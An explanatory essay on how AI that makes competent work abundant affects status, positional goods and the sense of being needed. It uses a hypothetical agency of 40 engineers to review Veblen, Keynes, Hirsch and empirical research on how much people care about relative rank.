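# Status, being needed and scarce roles when AI makes competence abundant

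## What status and purpose goods are, and why abundance does not supply them

People value a dry house or a correct diagnosis for what it does for them. They value a chief engineer's post, a prize or a reputation as the person to ask largely for the standing it gives them among other people. Economists and psychologists have written about such social goods for more than a century. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the subject more important because it makes competent work cheap and plentiful. An AI system can give every member of a committee a capable adviser on tax law, but it cannot make every member the best tax adviser in the room. Once all the members can consult the system, they may also stop consulting the colleague who held that place, even though the colleague still has the rank.

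### Status, esteem, prestige and dominance

Status is a person's standing in the eyes of a group, shown in the respect, attention and deference its members give. Esteem is one person's good opinion of another's abilities or character. A teacher can hold every pupil in a class in high esteem, but each pupil's status depends on how the class treats that pupil compared with the others. Esteem from others also supports a person's self-esteem. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, the economist Thorstein Veblen (1899) called the respect of one's neighbours "the usual basis of self-respect" and thought that hardly anyone could do without it for long. He believed the apparent exceptions, mostly strongly religious people, relied instead on the approval of a supernatural witness.

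Status is different from power, though the same position often carries both. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, a comparison of human children with other primates, uses a definition of power as control over what happens to others, through granting or withholding resources they value. A manager who sets everyone's hours has power but may have hardly any status.

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish two routes to high status: dominance, which is deference gained by force or the threat of it, and prestige, which is deference that others give freely. They argue that prestige arose because humans learn a great deal by copying each other, so natural selection favoured learners who could identify the most successful people and copy them. Copying works better at close range and over a long time, so learners came to flatter and defer to the people they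 had chosen, in order to stay near them. Once many people did this, newcomers could see whom the others deferred to and start by copying those people.

On this account, people defer to skilled people in exchange for access to their skill, so a machine with the same skill, open to everybody, removes one reason to defer. It is much less clear how quickly prestige would respond. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports both kinds of hierarchy in real groups but no link between either kind and members' knowledge of the task, which suggests that deference can be only weakly related to the ability it is supposedly given for. Cheng's *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* also lists benefits other than knowledge that prestigious people provide, such as getting a whole group to cooperate, and a system that answers technical questions would not obviously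 replace these.

### Status goods and purpose goods

A status good is anything people value because it gives or shows standing relative to others, such as the captain's armband in a village football team. A purpose good is anything people value because it makes their efforts matter to others, above all being needed and relied upon, as a grandfather is when he collects his grandchildren from school on Tuesdays.

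Status goods and purpose goods are lost in different ways. A captain's armband would not mark anyone out if every player wore one, but every family in the street could have a grandfather who does the school run on Tuesdays without spoiling the role for the others. A free and reliable school bus may end the grandfather's role even though nobody has outranked him, and it would not affect the captain's standing. Many status goods are positional goods, meaning scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, so getting one depends on one's place relative to others (economists define the term in several competing ways). Purpose goods need not be scarce, but they depend on somebody else's unmet need.

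Jobs usually provide both status and purpose, but it is easy to overrate how much purpose they provide. Susskind (2023) reports mixed survey results in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*. When researchers asked adults in seventeen advanced economies what gives their lives meaning, 25 per cent mentioned their occupation. In the United Kingdom, almost 40 per cent of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Purpose goods also exist outside paid work. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson counts being a parent, or a trusted adviser to others in the community, among the roles central to most people's identity.

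### Veblen on comparison, Keynes on purpose

Veblen argued that people keep accumulating wealth after they have enough to live on because of emulation, the wish to compare well with others. In his history, men first prized property as booty, proof of a successful raid. As settled industry left fewer chances for exploits, property of any sort became the most easily recognised evidence of success. In time wealth became honourable in itself, and inherited wealth even more so than earned wealth. He thought that people below their community's usual standard are chronically dissatisfied, while those who reach it soon get used to it and strain to rise further above the average. Veblen concluded that a community might conceivably satisfy its wants for food and comfort, but that no growth in its total wealth, however evenly shared, could satisfy everyone's desire to excel everyone else.

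The history is speculative, but the conclusion depends only on the premise that people want a better position than others have. How strongly they want it is an empirical question.

Veblen also described a "repugnance to all futility of effort", a motive that he tied to an instinct of workmanship and that does not begin with comparison to others. He argued that under private property this motive largely merges with emulation, because owning more than other people is the easiest way to show that one's effort achieved something. If he was right, someone who loses rank and someone who loses purpose may describe the same feeling, even though the causes differ and the remedies presumably would too.

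Three decades later, the economist John Maynard Keynes was more hopeful about abundance. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever others' situation, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them brings a sense of superiority. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level, but he thought people might soon meet their absolute needs so fully that they would prefer to turn their energies to non-economic purposes.

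Keynes worried that, because evolution had fitted people for the struggle for subsistence, the end of that struggle would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". He wondered whether to expect a general nervous breakdown, and thought he already saw one among the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to do their old tasks but had found nothing they liked better. He did think it would remain reasonable to work for the benefit of others after it had stopped being reasonable to work for one's own. But that holds only while others still lack something that a human being has to provide.

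Keynes was, if anything, too cautious about growth. *Revisiting Keynes* (Pecchi and Piga, 2008), a collection of economists' replies to his essay, gives an average growth rate of 2.9 per cent a year over half a century, which would multiply living standards seventeenfold over a full century. Yet people did not stop wanting more, and the fifteen-hour week he had imagined did not arrive. Robert Frank, one of the contributors, thinks Keynes defined relative needs far too narrowly. People want quality and judge it by what surrounds them, even though few consciously want to outdo their neighbours. For example, a five-year-old Saab that its owner is tired of would have amazed a driver in 1935. Another contributor, Jean-Paul Fitoussi, argues that even absolute needs are partly relative, because they include whatever a person must have to take part in society. He also points out, as Keynes did not,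 that if every income grows eightfold, the gaps between incomes grow eightfold as well.

These replies imply that much of ordinary life involves the status competition Veblen described rather than the absolute needs Keynes described, but the distinction still holds. A patient gains from a cure no matter how many others get it too, and abundant competence can spread gains of that kind.

Purpose also differs from comfort in how it relates to income. Stevenson reviews evidence that life satisfaction rises with income, both within and between countries, though each extra dollar adds less. But in a Gallup poll across 132 nations, people in poor countries reported more meaning in life than people in rich ones, a difference that disappears once researchers allow for religiosity. In Japanese government data, *ikigai*, the sense that one's life has a purpose, does rise with income, but only weakly,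 and it is much more strongly associated with volunteering and community life. These correlations don't show what a sudden jump in income would do, but they make it hard to believe that income alone brings purpose.

Stevenson also continues the housewives' story past where Keynes left it. Household appliances at first raised the standard of housework instead of freeing time, and by 1963 the writer Betty Friedan was describing what Stevenson calls a meaning gap, in which women were relentlessly active but had no compelling purpose. Many women then built new roles in education, civic life and paid work, and the share of women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century. So people can adjust to losing a traditional purpose, but much of that adjustment came through paid work, where AI now offers a substitute for human workers.

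### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The research organisation METR rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they complete about half the time, measured in a human expert's working time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the pace of improvement had not slowed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by trial and reward, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solutions. In 2023, Susskind had already listed medical diagnosis among the tasks passing to machines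 that people had long thought only humans could do. AI lags in work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America also reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

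### An agency with 40 engineers

Suppose a public agency employs 40 engineers to look after a region's bridges, tunnels and flood defences. Two hold head posts, with a say over budgets and assignments, and each year one engineer wins a prize for the best piece of work. Each engineer also has a subject that colleagues ask them about, such as how old suspension cables corrode or why a certain pumping station floods. The director now gives all 40 a strong AI system that can answer most of the questions they used to ask each other.

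Before the system arrives, two of the 40 engineers, or 5 per cent, hold a head post, and the one annual prize would take 40 years to reach everyone even if nobody won twice. But all 40 are the person to ask about something. The system doesn't add head posts or prizes, however good everyone's work becomes. The good most at risk is being the person to ask, which everyone had. An engineer with a question about cables can get a sound answer from the system within a minute, without walking down the corridor to the cable expert. The bridges may well be safer as a result, but the expert has less reason to feel needed.

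The head posts could also change. A head keeps the power to assign work even if nobody wants the head's technical advice, so the post could lose its prestige and carry only authority. If the system helps some engineers more than others, different people may win the prize, or the judges may no longer be able to tell whose work they are judging.

The director has to decide what to do about all this, and faces roughly these questions:

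1. Which of these goods are truly zero-sum, so that one engineer's gain always means an equal loss to others, and which could the agency simply create more of?
2. How much do the engineers care about rank, and what would they give up for it?
3. What is it worth to an engineer to have colleagues who depend on them, and how much of that survives a machine substitute, an AI system able to do the same task whether or not anyone uses it?
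4. What happens to standing when the system lifts everybody's work, perhaps the weakest engineers' most of all?
5. What changes if the system becomes better at engineering than all 40 of them?
6. What will they compete for then?
7. Which of their losses matter morally?
8. How can the agency protect standing and purpose, and at what cost to the work it exists to do?
9. By what rule should it fill the two head posts: merit, lottery, rotation, election, or something else?
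10. May it let an AI system choose who gets them?

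## Deciding whether a good is really zero-sum

The director's first question is which of the engineers' goods are zero-sum and which the agency could create more of. Status is only sometimes zero-sum, since a prize is, equal respect is not, and esteem is only partly so. The purpose a grandfather finds in doing the school run is not zero-sum. Everyone can also lose a good that nobody was competing for. The economist Fred Hirsch drew most of the distinctions needed to answer the question.

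### Hirsch's two economies

Hirsch asked why affluent societies kept pursuing growth even though its results disappointed them. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* (1976), part of his book *Social Limits to Growth*, he agreed with Veblen that growth cannot satisfy the desire for distinction, and he said the same of exclusive access and leadership. He divided the economy into two parts. The material economy covers output for which labour productivity can keep rising, including services that machines can take over without customers noticing a loss of quality. The positional economy covers goods, posts and social relationships that are scarce in some absolute or social sense, or that crowding spoils.

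Hirsch never precisely defined a positional good. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) infers from Hirsch's usage that he meant a good in fixed supply, though more of it may be possible at lower quality or in the long term. Access to such goods usually depends on a person's place in the distribution of income or, for jobs, of qualifications.

Under this division, AI moves much expert advice into the material economy. Hirsch drew on the economist Roy Harrod's idea of "oligarchic wealth", meaning satisfactions that a minority can enjoy but most people never could. Harrod's examples included mansions and private parks, which take many servants to keep up. A personal staff of tax lawyers and engineers used to be the same kind of wealth, but an AI adviser can make much of that staff's work available to everyone.

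Supply can be fixed for several reasons. Physical scarcity affects goods that nobody can produce more of, such as Old Masters or natural coastline. Direct social scarcity affects goods that people enjoy because they are scarce, such as status symbols. A larger supply spoils them. Incidental social scarcity affects goods that people enjoy for their own sake but that other users spoil, such as an "undiscovered" holiday resort. Hirsch put leadership in this last group because he thought sharing it was less enjoyable than leading alone.

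The agency's annual prize is directly scarce, because if all 40 engineers won it, none of them would be very pleased. A head post is scarce more incidentally. An engineer may want it in order to decide which bridges to repair first, and sharing that decision with a second person makes that harder.

When too many people want a positional good, Hirsch expected one of three outcomes. If nothing limits access, the good becomes crowded. His main example was the suburb, which fills up with houses until a newer suburb cuts it off from the countryside that people moved there for. If property rights or zoning limit access, as with holiday land, the good goes to the highest bidders, and only people with high enough incomes relative to others can afford it. For leadership jobs, he expected employers to screen harder and candidates to spend more years in education to reach jobs that once took fewer.

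All of these could happen to the agency's head posts. The director could split the two posts among eight people, leaving each with little to decide. The director could give a post to whichever candidate accepted the lowest salary. Or the agency could start requiring a doctorate where a first degree used to be enough. Ambitious engineers would then spend years on doctorates, while the number of heads stayed at two.

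### Three definitions and one degree

Later writers changed the meaning of "positional good". Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, uses the term for goods that people judge most heavily by their surroundings. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he reports, take the smaller house. But when they choose between four weeks' holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, most prefer the four weeks. So housing is positional for Frank, even though builders can keep building more of it, and holidays are not. In a 2004 lecture, *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, he gives the example of a suit that is nice because it compares well with the suits around it.

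Philosophers mostly follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift in defining positional goods. In *More on Positional Goods*, Brighouse (2004) describes them as goods whose absolute value to a person depends on that person's place in the distribution of the good. Legal representation is one of Brighouse and Swift's examples. A competent lawyer is worth less to a litigant whose opponent has hired a better one, whether or not the litigant feels envy.

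An engineering degree shows how far the definitions differ.

- In Hirsch's sense an ordinary degree is not positional, because universities can admit more students. The senior job it leads to is positional, and so is a degree from an elite university with a near-fixed number of places.
- In Frank's sense the degree is positional to the extent that people judge it against other people's degrees. If they mostly value what they learned, it is not.
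- In Brighouse and Swift's sense the degree is positional in so far as its value on the job market depends on how many others have one. They set no minimum for how large that part must be, and they even count health as a "latent" positional good, because healthier applicants have an edge.

In *Note Biografiche*, Fred Hirsch's son Donald gives the example of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which put its course materials online for anyone to use but stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. MIT could share its lectures with more people at no cost, but it could not add student places in the same way.

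Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's concept is the more basic one, and his example is persuasive. Ten people live in a society with three attractive jobs, and employers give those jobs to the three people with the most education. If all ten get another year of schooling, there are still only three attractive jobs, and the same people may well get them. Taking education away from the top three would not create a fourth attractive job either. Rank in education matters here only because the jobs are scarce.

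The jobs may be less scarce over a longer period. In *Priority and Position*, Freiman (2014) argues that growth can create more opportunities for people low in the educational ranking without moving them up it. He separates goods that are positional in principle, where no increase in supply could help those with less, from goods that are positional only in practice, where growth would help too little or too late. The top place in a ranking is positional in principle, because only one person can hold it. The number of head posts at the agency is fixed this year and probably next year, but it could change within twenty years.

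### Zero-sum, or worse than zero-sum

Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game: "what winners win, losers lose." Tyssedal accepts this only as a rough description. It is exact when supply is absolutely fixed, because then nobody can get the good without taking it from someone or outbidding them. But in many of Hirsch's examples, supply is only nearly fixed. Builders can add a few houses to a suburb without ruining it, and the agency could probably add a third head, for flood defences, without making the other two posts worthless, though it could not add twenty.

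In *A Losing Game*, Drissen (2023) questions whether the winner's gain equals the loser's loss. If Ana and Ben compete to lead a political party, and Ana has wanted the job all her life while Ben is lukewarm, her gain from winning is unlikely to match his loss. A gain of 5 might go with a loss of 1, or of 10. Drissen therefore prefers to call competition over goods in Brighouse and Swift's sense "win-lose", meaning that somebody must lose when somebody wins, but the gains and losses need not sum to zero. She considers the reply that the total amount of status is fixed, however people feel about their share. She answers that people only have status attached to a job, a house or some other thing, and these have value of their own.

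I think both sides of this are right about different quantities.

Places in a ranking are zero-sum. If an engineer rises from fifth to third, two colleagues drop one place each. But the value of those places to the people who hold them need not be zero-sum, because the engineer may gain more or less from the move than the two colleagues lose.

When the total falls below zero, the cause is usually the effort people spend competing. Suppose twelve engineers apply for a head post and each spends 50 hours preparing. If each then doubles that effort to keep up with the others, the twelve spend 1,200 hours instead of 600, and one of them still gets the post. Hirsch compared this to a crowd: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." Tyssedal counts such waste among Hirsch's main points and stresses that it can arise without vanity. People who simply like the sea will outbid each other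 for a fixed stretch of shore.

Frank compares the process to a military arms race, which happens because falling behind in arms is more dangerous than falling behind in domestic comfort. He argues that if rank mattered equally in everything, nobody would have a reason to shift spending from one thing to another.

Some contests produce enough benefit to justify the effort spent on them. Henderson's *Some Status Games Are Worth Playing* summarises the economist Roger Congleton's argument that status games are not always wasteful, and Drissen notes that competition for surgeons' jobs may give patients better care. If the 1,200 hours teach the candidates how to run an engineering office, the region gets some benefit from them.

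### Four tests

These arguments give the director four things to check about any good:

1. Is the supply fixed, and over what period?
2. Does one person's share lose value as others gain the good?
3. Could anyone make a substitute?
4. Would the good survive if nobody compared themselves with anybody else?

The table applies them to seven goods and treats being needed separately from being relied upon. Colleagues need an engineer if they would do worse without that engineer's help, and they rely on the engineer if they count on that help. People rely every night on a pump operator whom any of ten others could replace, but hardly anyone needs that particular operator.

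| Good | Fixed supply? | Loses value as others gain it? | Possible substitute? | Survives without comparison? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being the best | Yes, one place per ranking | Yes | Only a place in another ranking | No | Zero-sum in places |
| Head post | Nearly | Yes, because sharing divides the authority | Partly, in other responsible jobs | The authority does; much of the prestige does not | Close to zero-sum, and the contest can be worse |
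| First discovery | One per problem, but new problems arise | Yes, on the same problem | For the knowledge, not for the credit | The knowledge does; the credit does not | Zero-sum on each problem, not overall |
| Esteem | No, but it gets harder to earn as others improve | Partly | Partly, in another group's esteem | Partly | Competitive, but not strictly zero-sum |
| Being needed | No | Only if others offer the same help | Yes, and it removes the good | Yes | Not zero-sum, but all can lose it at once |
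| Being relied upon | No | Only if others take over the task | Yes, once people use it | Yes | Not zero-sum, but all can lose it at once |
| Equal respect | No | No, it requires that others have it too | No | No, it consists in ranking as an equal | Everyone can have it |

Being the best is the clearest case of a zero-sum good. Freiman retells a story in which the soprano Maria Callas demanded one dollar more than the second-highest-paid singer at any opera house where she performed. No budget could have satisfied two singers with that demand. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) calls such goods position-defined because they consist in holding a certain place. A race could give gold medals to everyone who beat a set time, but the medals would no longer distinguish the fastest runner, and many competitors presumably want that distinction.

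Esteem is harder to classify. In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit (2000) argue that it is in limited supply even for qualities everyone could have, like honesty, because people judge one another against what is normal in their group. Where nearly all dog-owners clean up after their dogs, doing so earns an owner little credit and failing to do so earns a lot of disapproval. So esteem becomes harder to win as more people try to win it. But Brennan and Pettit attribute only a good part of esteem to comparison, not all of it, so it may still be possible for everyone in a group to think better of everyone else than before.

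Equal respect shows why the comparison test is not enough. Cass writes about civic status, a person's rank as a citizen. It is also a relative position, but everyone can hold it at once because it is the position of an equal. If some citizens rank above the rest, the others lose it. Cass thinks civic equality is compatible with unequal esteem, so a celebrated musician does not make the audience second-class citizens, provided everyone has the same basic liberties and economic gaps are not too large. Similarly, the agency can give one engineer a prize without respecting the other 39 any less as colleagues.

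### Why being needed is different

For most positional goods, a substitute helps the people who are short of the good. As Tyssedal notes, fixed supply matters little in practice when something just as good is readily available. A second pleasant beach, for example, makes the first less scarce. But when the good is being needed, a substitute helps the person who wants help, while the person who used to give it loses what they valued.

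Suppose each of the 40 engineers answers five questions a week from colleagues, 200 in all, and the AI system takes over 160 of them, spread evenly across the engineers. Each engineer now answers one question a week. No engineer has overtaken another or gained the questions that others lost. The gains go to the people who ask. The agency has more help than before, but its engineers help one another only a fifth as often.

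One human expert can reduce another's importance too. If an agency hires a second specialist in suspension cables, colleagues need the first one less. But that effect is local, and the agency can usually avoid it by giving the two specialists different bridges. A general AI system can cover cables, pumps and tunnels in the same week, so moving to another subject protects a specialist less.

Colleagues need the cable expert less as soon as they have access to a good machine substitute, even if they never open it, but they keep relying on the expert until they start using the system instead. If they keep asking the expert out of habit or trust, the expert is still relied on but may suspect that colleagues no longer need to ask.

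A prize that one engineer wins this year can go to another next year. The director can't redistribute the lost occasions of being needed in the same way, because no colleague gained them. But the agency could find new needs for people to meet without taking anything from anyone, whereas giving one person first place means denying it to everyone else.

### One ranking or eight

In a single ranking of the 40 engineers, with no ties, 20 are in the lower half. If AI doubles the quality of everyone's work, 20 are still in the lower half. If AI helps the weakest engineers most, different people may be in the lower half, but there will still be 20 of them.

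Now suppose the agency ranks its engineers separately on eight things, such as bridges, tunnels, flood defences and the training of junior staff. At most eight people can come first in something, so at least 32 will be first in nothing. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about seven different winners. In practice, a strong engineer is likely to do well in several rankings. If one person came first in five, there could be at most four winners.

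More engineers can have a top-five place than a first place. Eight rankings of the same 40 engineers have 40 top-five places in total, so in principle every engineer could be in the top five at something. But each ranking still has 20 engineers in its lower half, so the average engineer is in the lower half of four rankings.

The eight first places are worth the same only if the engineers value the eight rankings equally. If they all admire bridge design and nobody cares about training, being the best trainer brings little status. If they add the eight scores into one overall score, 20 people are again in the lower half.

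Freiman's condition sounds like the opposite, but it applies to self-respect rather than status. He argues that more rankings can improve everyone's self-respect if people value the rankings *differently*, and he cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that each person can give most weight to whatever they do well. A tunnel engineer who cares mainly about tunnels can have high self-respect as the best at tunnels whatever others think, but the engineer's status depends on what they think. If the 40 split into eight groups of five, each caring only about its own ranking, there are eight winners with four admirers each, whereas the winner of a single ranking that everyone cared about would have 39.

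How far this can go in a whole society is in dispute. Will Wilkinson, writing for the Cato Institute, argued that competition for position need not produce a loser for every winner, because people can leave one status contest and join another. Crooked Timber's *Class, Flatus, Parties* (2006) is a sceptical reply. The economist Vlad Tarko, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), has a model in which markets tend to break the worst positional goods into competing hierarchies, while governments often prop up a single one. Cass gives a reason for caution about the model's prediction, which is that a Paralympic champion may gain a great deal of self-respect from winning and still face stigma everywhere else.

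A director who announces eight prizes cannot make the engineers admire all eight winners. Brennan and Pettit point out that people cannot decide to think well of someone, because esteem is an involuntary response to what they believe about that person. Extra prizes will create extra status only where the engineers already respect the work, or come to respect it.

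## Estimating how much people care about rank

An engineer who drops from third place to fifth loses something only if they care about rank. So the director also needs to know how much people care about rank and what they would give up for it. Researchers have asked people to choose between imaginary worlds, compared people's life satisfaction with other people's incomes, and let volunteers spend real money on status in a laboratory. All three methods suggest that many people care about their relative position, but estimates of how much range from hardly at all to almost entirely.

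### Choosing between two worlds

Solnick and Hemenway surveyed 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health for *Is more always better?* (1998). Each question offered two imaginary worlds, as in Frank's choice between houses. For income, respondents chose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

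The answers varied a lot between goods. Physical attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor were among the most positional, and holiday time was the least, which fits Frank's contrast between houses and holidays. In a 2005 follow-up quoted in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the same researchers found health and safety among the least positional. Intelligence and a supervisor's praise are close to what makes up a professional reputation, so engineers may care more about their rank in these than in holiday time.

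A simple formula turns such choices into a number. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

ln(own income) − *a* × ln(others' income),

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each doubling of one's own income adds the same amount. The number *a* is the weight a person puts on what others earn. It is 0 for someone who ignores other people's incomes and 1 for someone who cares only about the ratio between their own income and others'. A person prefers the first world if

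ln 50,000 − *a* ln 25,000 > ln 100,000 − *a* ln 200,000.

Others earn eight times as much in the second world as in the first, while the respondent earns twice as much, so moving the terms with *a* to one side gives *a* × ln 8 > ln 2. Since ln 8 is three times ln 2, *a* must be greater than 1/3.

If the formula holds for the Harvard respondents, about half of them had an *a* above 1/3. Their answer gives only a lower limit, but a second question can add an upper one. Suppose someone who picks the first world would swap it for a world where everybody, including them, earns $200,000. Their own income would be four times as high and everyone else's would be eight times as high, so their *a* must be below ln 4 / ln 8, or 2/3.

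The larger *a* is, the less abundance can raise satisfaction. If AI doubled every income, satisfaction would rise by (1 − *a*) × ln 2. With *a* at 1/3, people would gain two thirds as much satisfaction as if only their own income had doubled, and with *a* at 1 they would gain none.

The formula reduces others' income to an average, so it measures how far a person is from that average, not their rank. It doesn't specify who the others are, and it counts a colleague who earns more in the same way as one who earns less. It also doesn't separate wanting rank from wanting what rank helps a person buy. Respondents may not have believed that prices would be the same in both worlds, because where most people earn $200,000, someone on $100,000 will probably be outbid for a house near a good school. Some may therefore have chosen the first world because they wanted the house, not the rank.

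The choices were also hypothetical, and the sample may matter. *Mea Culpa* quotes a finding that students of economics, law and social sciences made more positional choices than students of technology and natural sciences, so engineers might care less about position than these surveys suggest. People who want to be ahead also may not want to be far ahead. The University of Vermont summed up a later survey by Solnick with the phrase "Just ahead of the Joneses".

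### Other people's incomes and life satisfaction

Studies of life satisfaction use people's actual incomes rather than imaginary worlds. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) used interviews from 1987 to 1994 in which 8,944 American adults living in couples rated their happiness from 1 to 7. He matched their answers to average earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy, and a rise in neighbours' earnings went with about as large a drop in happiness as a similar fall in one's own income. That would put *a* in the formula close to 1.

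Comparisons between countries, by contrast, suggest that *a* is close to 0. The formula predicts a gain of ln 2 when one person's income doubles and everyone else's stays the same, but a difference of only (1 − *a*) × ln 2 between two countries when one is twice as rich as the other. If *a* were close to 1, people in rich countries would be hardly more satisfied than people in poor ones. But Stevenson finds that well-being rises with the logarithm of income about as steeply between countries as within them, with no clear point at which it stops rising.

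Rich countries also tend to have cleaner water, better medical care and more freedom, which people can enjoy whatever their relative income. This is a likelier explanation than people comparing themselves only with their neighbours, because in a country twice as rich the neighbours are about twice as rich too. If this is right, the comparison between countries makes *a* look smaller than it is. Stevenson notes that happiness in the United States stagnated in the late twentieth century while incomes rose, though she attributes this partly to falling well-being among women as their social roles changed.

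Boyce, Brown and Moore, in *Money and Happiness* (2010), tested whether people care about how their income ranks rather than how far it is from the average. They used 86,679 observations of about 12,000 British adults from 1997 to 2004. They measured rank as the share of other people who earn less than a given person, from 0 for the lowest earner to 1 for the highest. After they controlled for age, education, health-related disability and other characteristics, the highest earner was 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied with life than the lowest. When they put rank and the logarithm of income into the same model, rank still predicted satisfaction and income added nothing to the prediction. They concluded, for much the same reason as Veblen, that economic growth might not make people happier.

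This result is weaker than it sounds. In any one year, a person's rank in the whole sample depends only on their income, so the test mostly shows which of two curves relating income to satisfaction fits better. The model with rank explains 8.38 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, only slightly more than the 8.26 per cent explained by the model with income. Rank also did better in comparisons within regions and within age groups. These are more convincing, because the same income can put someone near the top in one region and in the middle in another.

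But when Boyce and his co-authors followed the same people over time, the estimated effect of moving from the lowest rank to the highest shrank from 0.30 standard deviations to 0.06. Much of the original difference may therefore come from other traits of people who earn more, such as being more cheerful or healthier. They also concede that rank might change how people fill in the questionnaire, since someone who feels ahead of others may give a higher score without feeling any better.

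Their data also suggest that people compare themselves more with those who earn more than with those who earn less. The model fitted best when each higher earner counted 1.75 times as much as each lower earner. Among the agency's 40 engineers, the 20th-highest earner has 19 colleagues above and 20 below, and so is 51 per cent of the way up by a simple count. Giving the higher earners the extra weight lowers this to 20 / (20 + 1.75 × 19), or 38 per cent. If the engineers compare salaries in this way, one in the middle of the agency may feel well below the middle.

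### Paying for worthless decals

*The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could pay for status and nothing else. At the University of Essex, 224 participants in fixed groups of four earned tokens worth 50 pence each by dragging sliders on a screen to the halfway mark. They could keep the tokens or spend them on "decals", digital copies of the laboratory's logo that had no use and vanished at the end of each round. Everyone then saw how many decals each member of the group had bought. Half of the sessions showed the buyers' usernames and half hid them.

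In an average round of the first ten, almost two thirds of participants bought no decals. Those who did buy often spent a lot, and some spent everything they had earned. Showing usernames raised average spending by about one token, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but spending held up better in later rounds when names were visible. From the eleventh round on, participants could revise their purchase after seeing what the others had bought, and the share of buyers rose by 27 percentage points. Most of that increase came before anyone had revised a purchase. Freer and colleagues suspect that starting a new stage caused part of it, so small changes in the set-up can matter a lot.

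Among participants who spent some but not all of their tokens, spending rose by roughly one token for each one-token rise in the rest of the group's average spending. But someone who cares only about rank should buy exactly one decal more than the next person down, because any further decal costs money without raising their rank. Only about a third of buyers did this, and those who revised their purchases moved away from that amount more often than towards it. In the best-fitting model, people compare themselves with each group member separately, falling behind hurts more than an equal lead pleases, and each further step matters less when the gap is already large.

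Boyce and the Essex researchers agree that being behind matters more to people than being ahead, but they disagree about whether the size of the gap matters. The answer is important to the agency. An AI system might bring the weakest engineers closer to the best without changing anyone's rank. That would make the weakest engineers feel better if the size of the gap matters, but not if only rank does.

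Freer and colleagues acknowledge that a decal is a dull status symbol, and dragging sliders is unlike the work people build careers on. Evidence from real work is rarer. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) finds that professional athletes who earned less than average performed worse as the gap grew, and that the effect was stronger in high-performing teams. Rank may therefore affect the quality of people's work as well as their mood.

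### Standing among people one knows

Income is a poor measure of status in a workplace, where people may respect a colleague without knowing their salary. In *The Local Ladder Effect* (2012), Anderson, Kraus and colleagues measured status as respect and admiration within face-to-face groups, such as friends or co-workers. Across four studies, this local status predicted well-being better than socioeconomic status (income, education and occupation) did. The average standardised coefficient was 0.45, so a person one standard deviation higher in local status scored, on average, almost half a standard deviation higher in well-being.

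One of the studies followed business students from their course into their first jobs, where they had to earn standing among new people. Those whose standing rose became happier, and those whose standing fell became less happy. The students rated their own standing and happiness, so a student in low spirits might have marked down both. Another study tested in an experiment whether status causes well-being. Participants imagined meeting someone with either very high or very low standing, and those who felt higher in status as a result then reported greater well-being. An imagined meeting cannot show whether the effect lasts. Cameron Anderson told Medical Xpress (2012) that people get used to more money but that being respected possibly "just never gets old", an idea he still hoped to test at the time.

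Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed a much larger body of research on status in the sense of prestige, the deference that others give freely. To count as fundamental, in their view, a motive has to meet four criteria:

1. Satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, as well as passing moods.
2. It drives many kinds of behaviour in many settings.
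3. People want it for its own sake, and not only as a means to satisfy another motive.
4. It appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

They conclude that the desire for status meets all four. As evidence that it holds across cultures, they cite a study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. In every region, people who felt respected reported higher well-being. Evidence that people become unhappy when others earn more is less consistent in poor countries than in rich ones.

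However, people can feel respected without outranking anyone. The 123-country study asked people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and everyone in a village could answer yes to both. The finding is good evidence that people need respect, but much weaker evidence that they need to be ahead. An agency would have a far easier problem if its engineers mainly wanted respect than if they all wanted to be first.

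Critics of the review's conclusion doubt that people want status for its own sake. Some psychologists think the desire for status is a by-product of the need to belong, since groups tend to like the people they respect. Anderson and his co-authors answer that status still predicts well-being after researchers control for how accepted people feel. But they also say that high-status people get more attention, more say over joint decisions and better access to scarce resources, so people might want status for those benefits. For example, an engineer who wants to be head engineer to have more say over repairs would gain little from the title alone.

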